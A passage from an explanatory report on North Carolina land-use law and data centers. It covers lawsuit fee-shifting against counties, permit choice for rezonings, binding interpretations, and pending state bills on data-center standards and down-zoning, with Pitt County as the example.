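- A county that a court finds liable in one of these cases must pay the challenger's legal fees.

These changes strengthen the Chowan commissioners' concern about lawsuits. A landowner with no project may not think a lawsuit is worth the cost, but an industry association could bring one to set a precedent and recover its fees. If Pitt adopted permanent rules in November 2027, a challenger could sue over them until late 2030.

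The budget also extended permit choice to rezoning applications. If a developer applied to Pitt for a conditional rezoning in October 2026 and the county doubled its quarter-mile distance rule a year later, the developer could choose to have the application judged under the old rule. The commissioners could still refuse the rezoning, or ask the developer to accept the longer distance as a condition of approval.

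A new right to a binding interpretation may matter more for the industrial land. A person with standing can now ask a county in writing how its rules apply to particular facts, and the written answer binds the county unless a board or court changes it. An owner could ask whether a data center on the megasite needs a vote of the commissioners. Pitt would then have to decide whether its table or its written standards control, perhaps before it had corrected either. A freeze on development approvals might not stop the request, because an interpretation does not authorize construction.

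Several bills could change local powers again. Senate Bill 730 includes state rules on data centers' sound and water use, but Carolina Journal reported in August that it had been stalled in the Senate since 8 June. Hammett told Pasquotank's board that this bill and House Bill 1063 would each set state standards and approval processes, and that lawmakers could act within months. State standards could set a minimum that counties could exceed, or they could prevent counties from adopting stricter rules. Hammett feared the second outcome because the legislature had often limited local control over development.

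Other bills in the North Carolina General Assembly would restore the power to down-zone in particular places. *Senate Bill 833* (2026) covers Charlotte, Mecklenburg County and three of the county's towns. *Senate Bill 1075* (2026) covers five counties with military ties, including Craven and Lenoir, which both border Pitt. There is no sign that either has passed. If Senate Bill 1075 did, Craven and Lenoir could remove data centers from the uses allowed in their industrial districts without the property owners' consent, but Pitt still could not.
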